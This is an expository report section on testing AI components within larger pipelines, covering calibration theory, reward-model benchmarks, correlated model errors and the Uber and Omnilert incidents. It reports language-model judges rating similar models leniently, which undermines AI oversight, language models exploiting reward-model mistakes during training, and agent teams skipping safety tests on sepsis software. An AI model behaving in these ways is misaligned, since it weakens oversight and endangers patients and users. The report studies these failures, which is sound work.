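In some pipelines the scoring model comes second, as a check on the agent. Suppose an agent approves refunds and should refuse fraudulent claims, and a scoring model then blocks any approval that looks fraudulent. A fraudulent claim succeeds only if both miss it. If each misses 5% of fraudulent claims, the share that gets through is 0.25% only if their misses are statistically independent.

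That is correct only if the two make their mistakes independently. In general, if the components miss bad cases with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses among bad cases. With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.6, this is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Fraudulent claims paid, out of 10,000 |
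|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.49% | 49 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 168 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which most people would call negligible, nearly doubles the number of fraudulent payments. At 0.6, the scoring model misses 62% of the fraudulent claims that reach it, although its own test gave a miss rate of 5%. That test used all kinds of fraud, whereas in the pipeline the model sees only the fraud that has already fooled the agent. Correlations could arise because both firms used similar training data or built on the same general-purpose model. (The next section covers measurements of how strongly language models' errors correlate.)

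A company that uses component tests to choose a scoring model can easily choose the wrong one. A model that misses 10% of fraud, but whose misses are independent of the agent's, would let through 5% × 10% = 0.5% of fraudulent claims. That is about a sixth of the 3.1% that get past the model that does better in component tests.

The component tests again set a limit, since the two components can't both miss more than 5% of frauds. If the company can accept 5%, it needs no joint test. If it needs 1%, the correlation has to be below about 0.16, and someone must run both components on the same fraudulent claims to find out. The test needn't be enormous. Among 1,000 known frauds, independent components would both miss two or three, and components with a correlation of 0.6 would both miss about 31. The result would apply only to frauds like those in the test, and a fraudster who discovers a claim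 that gets past both components will send more like it.

### Scores that many customers can use safely

The component tests so far don't cover how customers would use the score. Another approach is to test for a property that makes a score reliable for every decision in a specified class. Ordinary accuracy isn't enough because, as *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out, an accurate model can still fail on the cases that matter most for a decision. For example, a fraud model might be excellent on average but badly wrong for payments near a bank's threshold.

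Calibration, the match between predicted chances and actual frequencies, is a better start. Someone who uses only a calibrated score can do no better, on average, than to treat it as the true probability. But calibration isn't accuracy either, as *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) emphasises. In the pool of 10,000 applicants with 2,000 qualified, a model that gives everybody a 20% chance of being qualified is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to interview.

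With more than two outcomes, full calibration becomes very hard to test. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, take the example of a company that sells hospitals a model for diagnosing skin lesions. The model gives a probability for each of seven conditions. If it rounded every probability to the nearest 10%, it could still produce 8,008 different predictions, and a tester would need enough patients who received each one. The data required grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

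Zhao and colleagues observed that an error in a prediction matters to a hospital only if it could change what the hospital does. They call their weaker requirement decision calibration. Let *ℓ*(*y*, *a*) be the cost of taking action *a* when the patient's condition is *y*, and let *δ* be the rule by which a hospital turns predictions into actions. The model is decision-calibrated if, for every cost function and decision rule in a specified class,

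E[*ℓ*(*Ŷ*, *δ*(*p̂*(*X*)))] = E[*ℓ*(*Y*, *δ*(*p̂*(*X*)))]

Here *p̂*(*X*) is the model's prediction for a patient, *Ŷ* is a condition drawn at random from that prediction, and *Y* is the patient's actual condition. The left side is the cost the hospital would expect if it believed the model, and the right side is the cost it will actually incur.

Two guarantees follow for any customer whose costs belong to the class. The customer can do no better by switching to a decision rule designed for some other costs in the class, and it can calculate its average losses in advance. The second is especially valuable in hiring, where the employer never finds out how good the rejected applicants were. If the score is decision-calibrated and the predicted chances of everyone the agent would reject add up to 400, the employer can expect to lose about 400 qualified people. It can then decide whether a human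 review is worth the money. (Someone must still have tested the model on a sample that included people who would have been rejected.)

The requirement is practical because customers usually have few options. If a hospital chooses among three actions, its decision rule divides the possible predictions into three regions, and the average prediction in each region has to match the average outcome. This must hold for every division that a loss function could produce. The repair algorithm searches for the division with the largest mismatch, shifts the predictions in each region to remove it, and repeats until no large mismatch remains. Zhao and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and conditions, and that the repair doesn't make the predictions less accurate, apart from a small sampling error.

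They tested the repair on a standard collection of skin-lesion images with a model that was about 90% accurate. In one example, a hospital decided only whether to treat. Before the repair, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the model's predictions implied. Afterwards the two almost matched. The gap also shrank across 500 randomly generated cost functions with three actions, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The benefits were smaller on ImageNet, a collection of everyday images with 1,000 categories, and the algorithm was more prone to overfitting there.

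The main practical problem is computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, even when customers choose between only two actions. Zhao and colleagues therefore use an approximate search, which could miss a mismatch. The problem matters less for a hiring score that predicts only whether someone is qualified, because ordinary calibration is much easier to check when there are two outcomes.

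### One predictor for many kinds of cost

A calibrated score is right on average but not necessarily informative, as the model that gives everyone 20% shows. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) adds a guarantee of quality. Its example is a medical prediction that doctors use both to advise a daily aspirin and to recommend a heart procedure. Mistakes in the two decisions do such different amounts of harm that one would normally train a separate model for each. An omnipredictor is a single model that does nearly as well as each of those models, even though its maker didn't know how much harm each mistake would do when training it.

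Formally, choose a family of cost functions *L* and a set of competing decision rules *C*. A predictor *f* is an omnipredictor if for every cost function *ℓ* in *L* there is a simple conversion *k* from scores to actions such that

E[*ℓ*(*y*, *k*(*f*(*x*)))] ≤ min over *c* in *C* of E[*ℓ*(*y*, *c*(*x*))] + *δ*

where *δ* is now a small permitted error. The conversion is essentially what the customer would do if the score were the true probability, like the threshold *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*) calculated earlier for a bank's fraud model. (The letters stood for costs there.)

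Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration is enough. A multicalibrated score is calibrated overall and within a large collection of overlapping subgroups. The proof is easiest to follow for applicants with the same score, say 0.3. A competing rule could beat the score only by telling the qualified people in that group from the unqualified ones. Multicalibration means that no rule in *C* can do this, because the rules' outputs have almost no correlation with the outcome among people with the same score. These rules therefore gain almost nothing by treating people in the group differently, and the best way to treat them alike is to act as if each had a 30% chance of being qualified.

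The last step requires the loss to be convex, which roughly means that the average of two actions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. The loss also mustn't jump when the action changes slightly. Gopalan and colleagues found counterexamples with non-convex losses, but later researchers relaxed the requirement. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), the result also covers non-convex losses if the predictor is calibrated overall and correct on average in each of a suitable collection of groups.

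For an existing score, a more modest check may be enough. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers how much any customer could gain by adjusting the score before using it. If the gain is large, the maker should repair the score. But an adjustment that helps one customer may harm another who weighs errors differently, so the paper develops a repair that works for all of them.

An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to match the best rule in *C*, so if none of those rules takes account of references, it may still miss everything that references reveal. Both kinds of guarantee are also about averages over a population like the one in the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't promise any particular patient a low expected loss.

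The guarantees also don't cover the four-fifths rule. They apply to costs that can be calculated for each person and then averaged, whereas a ratio of pass rates depends on two groups at once. If one group is less likely to be qualified according to the test data, a perfectly calibrated score can still produce a ratio of 0.62. A limit of ten interview slots raises a similar problem, because whether the agent should invite one applicant depends on the others. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) extends the theory to customers who make repeated decisions under constraints, but it requires the predictions to meet additional conditions.

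The guarantees miss the provisional-score problem for a different reason. A provisional score of 0.3 could be perfectly calibrated for people whose certificates haven't arrived. The harm comes from the agent rejecting them immediately when it could have waited a day. Decision calibration compares ways of choosing among the actions on the customer's list, so if "wait" isn't on the list, the comparison leaves out the harm of not waiting.

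The most important limit for an agent built on a language model is that decision calibration assumes the customer's decision about a person depends only on the score. An agent that also reads the CV may treat two people with the same score differently, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. Multicalibration offers a broader guarantee, but only for the subgroups and rules that the maker included, which are unlikely to describe everything a language model might notice in a CV.

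Zhao and colleagues suggest that makers advertise the class of loss functions for which their predictions are decision-calibrated, so that customers can check whether their own belongs to it. The hiring contract already names the tested population. The scoring firm could add this class, the permitted actions and the condition that the agent uses only the score. To check that last condition without rerunning the whole pipeline, an auditor could give the agent a hundred different CVs that all carry a score of 58 and see whether it treats any of them differently.

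## What experiments on chains of language models show

Researchers have also run experiments on whether a scoring model's test results predict what happens once another system uses its scores. Many of these experiments use reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model trains on the scores, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual component evaluation measures a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as people do.

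### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make RLHF extremely slow. Suppose a language model gives three answers to a question equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the answers correctly, so they get the same score on a test of accuracy. But training strengthens an answer according to how far its score is above the average, and the first reward model scores all three close to the average, so training with it is slower.

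The researchers capture this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model is likely to give. If *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to 1 ÷ ∛*V*. In the example, the second reward model's variance is 1,600 times the first's, so the minimum time with the first is about 12 times as long. (Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't remove the problem. A model can spread out the answers that the language model almost never gives and bunch together the ones it usually gives.)

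Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, because different language models tend to give different answers. Razin and colleagues proved that one reward model can be better than another for training some language models but worse for training others. A ranking that considers only the reward models can't capture this difference.

They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. Three of the reward models they compared had these properties:

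| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on answers from an existing dataset | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, with scores squeezed together | 100% | 0.111 |

The language model improved much more slowly with the perfect ranking than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training questions, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the study's design, because the researchers compared only a handful of reward models and had built one of them to be accurate but produce slow improvement. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the language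 model eventually learns to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes, which can lower true quality.

Some of the proofs assume a much simplified language model, and the largest models in the experiments had 8 billion parameters. The result would apply to a hiring agent that a company trains on the ranking model's scores, but not to an agent that only compares a score with a fixed threshold.

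### When a benchmark did predict use

Component tests predicted performance in best-of-N sampling well. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 questions, most of which require a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. They tested 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.87, so benchmark scores accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how well the models' choices turned out.

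The same benchmark was a much poorer guide to training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models for RLHF, each time starting from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the language model's average to about the same level, around 60. Some of the top scorers hardly helped because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using that reward model directly.

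The original RewardBench, an older benchmark, may have misled developers more seriously. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench correlated with worse results in the language models trained with them.

The contrast is informative because both pipelines use the same scores. In best-of-N sampling, the downstream step only picks the highest-scoring output, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. An agent that interviews the ten highest-ranked applicants works similarly, so a good test of the ranking should be a good guide to whom it interviews. The test would be a weaker guide to what an agent does if it learns from the scores or combines them with other information.

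### Models that make the same mistakes

When one model checks another, how well the check works depends on how often both fail on the same cases, as the correlation formula showed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

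Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying the scoring model and the agent from separate suppliers may therefore add less protection than it seems to, especially if both suppliers use the best models available.

The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. If all the employers used the same model, the figure would be 75%, since they would all pick the same people. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable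 for the job rather than rejected in error.

In a fuller simulation, where each employer could hire one person, sharing a single model led employers to miss more of the best applicants, much as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory of shared algorithms predicts. But employers did best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen ones. Choosing more diverse models can therefore leave employers worse off if those models are less accurate.

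Similar models also go easy on each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 0.09 above the independent rate, out of a possible 0.18, so their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this equals the correlation *ρ* in the formula for two checks. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was.

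In one study, nine language models judged written answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The study can't establish that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

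Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), the ten provide as much information as 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't support that. To correct for this, they run the judges on only a small set of examples with known answers and count the mistakes the judges share.

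Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two products designed only to make decisions. The two types made correlated errors, so passing cases from one to the other improved the results only slightly. The paper acknowledges that two products are too few to judge the whole class.

### Agents that follow the score

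An agent that sees the score might not check it at all. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits a pipeline that looks for illegal Bitcoin transactions. One model scores the risk of each transaction and wallet. One agent then gathers evidence, another finds relevant regulations, and a language model acting as judge issues a verdict with a written justification. A fixed rule can also flag a transaction because of the wallet's score, whatever the judge decides.

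One experiment tested the judge alone by changing only the risk score for each of 76 sets of evidence, using four language models and two prompts. The judge followed the score when the evidence consisted of anonymous numerical features, as it does in this dataset. Stronger models decided correctly when the evidence stated the facts explicitly. Hiding the score from the judge didn't remove its influence, because the first agent had seen it while choosing what evidence to collect.

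The judge had little effect on which transactions the pipeline flagged. The fixed rule accounted for about 94% of the flags, and a later check cancelled most of the judge's own flags, which fell on legal transactions. A company could have worked for months to improve the judge's test results and changed almost none of the pipeline's flags.

Chaughule and colleagues found similar patterns in two published systems. In the first, a detector selects suspicious computer activity and a language model writes a report on it. The researchers gave the language model 8 malicious and 18 harmless cases. It called all 26 malicious, even after the researchers removed the wording that presented each case as an alert. In the second, a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is, but the software assigns the same final label whatever the grade. Both audits used few cases and a small language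 model in place of the originals. Stronger models might do better in the first system, but they wouldn't fix the second, because its software ignores the grade.

An agent can be right to follow a score, and the guarantees for calibrated scores require it to use nothing else. But such an agent doesn't provide a second opinion. An employer can test whether its agent judges CVs independently of the score by repeating the experiment, giving the agent the same CV with scores of 45 and 75 and checking whether its assessment of the CV changes. In a dispute under the SCHUFA judgment, the result could also be evidence of how strongly the employer draws on the score.

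Sending a reliability rating along with the score might help. In *When Derived Measurements Mislead* (2026), a language model receives a patient's heart rhythm, which another model has inferred from a pulse sensor, and a label that rates the reading's reliability as high or low. In one worked example, a low rating changed the language model's response. In another, the rating belonged to a different patient, and the language model's wrong response went uncorrected. The label therefore helps only if it is accurate and stays attached to the right score, and the same applies to marking a score "provisional".

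Software that applies a fixed threshold acts on the score alone, so the choice of threshold matters even more. For example, a website might want at most 2% of the posts it allows to be harmful. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested ways of choosing thresholds to meet such targets on six datasets covering moderation, safety and search results. Simple methods exceeded the target in roughly half of the settings. A method called Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only if it passes a statistical test on labelled examples, exceeded the target in 7.8% of them. The scoring models were the same, so most of the failures came from how the threshold was chosen.

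### Tidy answers from damaged evidence

Information can also become unreliable as it passes from one stage to the next. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) took 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and damaged the evidence by compressing it, leaving parts out, or adding conflicting information. A language model, GLM-5.2, made a decision on each version, audited that decision, and then dealt with any problem in a third stage called escalation.

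| Evidence | Decisions in the required format | Decisions counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 51% | 51% |
| Compressed | 85% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 0% |

A company that monitored only the format would have concluded that damaging the evidence improved the pipeline. The audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs on damaged cases, but the escalation stage recovered none of the 112 cases where its output was correctly formatted.

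The zeros are less alarming than they look. An output counted as successful only if it had the right format and the model had marked the result as valid. If the evidence was too damaged to support a decision, refusing to mark the result as valid may have been the right response. No person checked the outcomes independently. The format also failed about half the time on undamaged evidence. The experiment was a single run with one model, so another model or a better format might give different results.

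The study is still a useful warning about a common safeguard. Software between two systems often checks that a score is a number between 0 and 100 and that no field is empty. A summary that has lost half of an applicant's work history would pass that check. Even detecting the loss helps the applicant only if the pipeline can fetch the missing pages or send the case to a person.

### How errors grow when agents work together

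Other experiments compare whole arrangements of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, giving each the same tools and about the same amount of computation. In the independent arrangement, several agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In the centralised arrangement, one agent hands out the work and reviews the results.

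The study's best-known figures are its reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computation the agents' coordination failures cause, not how much more often their final answers were wrong. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Even that average hides large differences between tasks. The last column below divides the centralised team's failure rate by the single agent's.

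| Task | Single agent succeeds | Centralised team succeeds | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 0.57 |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 1.00 |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 1.02 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 1.66 |

Financial analysis divides into parts, such as reading company filings and following the news, so several agents could search more widely than one. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last, and the team wasted effort on messages about things a single agent could see for itself. Independent agents did even worse, succeeding only 17% of the time. On a set of command-line tasks, however, central review reduced success by 19% relative to a single agent, while independent agents did slightly better than a single agent.

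A team can therefore fail much less often, or much more often, than the same model working alone. A statistical model based on features of the task and the team picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in how well teams did. Its predictions are good enough for choosing a design but not for certifying one. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six sets of tasks had only 20 examples each. The independent agents also never read each other's work, so the study is weaker evidence about a chain in which an agent acts on another model's score.

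### Teams that act less safely than their members

Success rates don't measure whether a team behaves as safely as its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), individual agents and teams built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to build software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

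No agent could meet both the detection goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even with no false alarms, the average cost per patient would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445, which is above the cost goal. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would give up.

Each team had a manager that divided the work and eight programmers that each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's software, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 points for the remaining two, which were less capable.

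A repeat of the experiment used software that recommends news articles, where the safety goal was to avoid misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a single-agent test sometimes predicted the team's behaviour quite well, but a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on another.

A single agent's sepsis software scored 0.241 higher for safety than a team's on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered this. They kept to their own parts, much like the engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews. Among runs that were alike in these three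 respects, the gap was only 0.039.

This evidence about the cause is good but not conclusive. Another language model judged from the records whether each behaviour had occurred, and it had information about how each run turned out, although it was instructed to rely only on direct quotations. In the news experiment, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

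Several remedies didn't work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager both wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and worked with a programmer who served as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. It also worked for most models in the news experiment, though one still had a gap of 8 points. In a third set of experiments, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on the model with the clearest gap.

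Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and every agent in a team used the same one. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one. That is reasonable when the alternative is missed sepsis, but it might not be for every trade-off. For oversight, the bigger difference from a commercial pipeline is that their safety lead could open and edit everyone's files. An employer could give one person authority over the threshold and the agent's instructions, but that person couldn't fix the ranking model without the scoring firm's help.

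## Whether a failure can be traced to one part

An employer who wants a scoring firm to fix its model usually has to show that the model caused the harm. Investigators have reconstructed two failures in enough detail to test how far this is possible. In one, the same company wrote both the software that labelled objects and the software that acted on the labels. In the other, people acted on an AI system's alert. In both, a wrong label passed from one stage to the next, though neither case is quite like the hiring pipeline.

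### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software recorded.

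The perception software worked like a scoring model. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and the system used the label to predict where the object would go. The planning software acted on those predictions by steering and braking.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
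| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but every time her label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it predicted her path from what objects with the new label usually do. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian,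 and it never gave Herzberg that label.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the planner to wait one second before any emergency braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The pause was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second. The planner was then allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the planner sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

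A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the effect of changing one of the planner's rules depended on the others. Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because the planner still wouldn't have braked hard for a collision it couldn't prevent. If Uber had dropped that rule too, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, because the planner limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber later adopted as well, the speed would have been about 23 mph. Loosening the limit without the other two changes would have made no difference.

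The Volvo also had its own emergency brakes, which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. A component evaluation of Volvo's brakes would therefore have given a good result, even though the brakes were off when Uber's software was driving.

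A test of the perception software alone could have caught the changing labels if it had included people crossing outside crosswalks and tracked the labels given to each person over several seconds. A test on single images might have missed the problem, because much of the harm came from the label changes. The planner would probably have passed its own test, since it did what Uber had designed it to do.

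Uber could have run a fairly simple end-to-end evaluation by driving the car towards a dummy with a bicycle on a closed track, with nobody ready to take over. It already used motorised dummies to train its operators. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a similar test on a standard Volvo after the crash, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but those trips tested the software and an operator together. If an alert operator had braked for a pedestrian and prevented a crash, the trip would not have shown what the software would have done alone.

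Before resuming testing, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without pausing first. Uber and Volvo also solved the radar conflict, so Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation, the newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But because Uber changed several parts of the software together, the simulation can't show which change alone would have been enough.

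Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Fortune (2019) reported that a county attorney had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family.

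The NTSB also named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely checked the camera footage. Research cited by the board shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone partly fits Vasquez. She could have prevented the crash, but Uber had made her the main safeguard in a job that people do badly.

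### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera images for guns. When it finds a possible gun, trained safety staff review the image and either cancel the alert or confirm it and call the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who had been holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

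| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

One of the three officials who cancelled the alert worked with the county police, so the police department had someone who knew, 17 minutes before its officers arrived, that the alert was false. The description of the call as a "suspicious person with a weapon" also left out the two most useful facts, that a camera system had raised the alarm and that safety staff had rejected it. The officers drew their guns, and WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the police defended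 their response.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

A component evaluation of Omnilert might have found that it mistook certain hand positions or objects for guns. But the schools had reviewers because they expected false alarms, and officials said the system had worked as intended. A test of the reviewers would have gone well, since they cancelled the alert within two minutes. The problem appeared only after the cancellation, so an end-to-end evaluation would have needed a drill in which Omnilert sent a false alert after school hours, the reviewers cancelled it, and the testers kept watching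 what everyone else did.

The inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of Omnilert's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police, so a principal who sees an alert without its outcome should assume it is probably false. But the system sent an alarming image first and the correction separately. The schools could send principals only confirmed alerts, or require the police dispatcher to check an alert's status before sending officers. The dispatcher's check would work even if someone missed a message, though it might add a few seconds to the response in a real emergency.

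People still disagree about what triggered the detector. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general said that Omnilert had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race. But a detector that never receives a person's race can still produce more false alarms for one group, so testing for bias would require comparing false-alarm rates across groups. The student's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software could answer.

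The schools retrained administrators and reminded police officers of the procedures. In November 2026, four of the students, all Black teenagers, sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They allege that Omnilert provided its service negligently, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing them. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the allegation that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

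The headline *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test for the makers of such detectors. Omnilert could argue that the cancellation broke the causal chain between its mistake and the armed response. The students could reply that the maker of a product with so many false alarms should design its messages so that nobody misses a cancellation. The students' argument concerns the handover and would still apply even if the detector's error rate were reasonable.

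### Sorting failures by type

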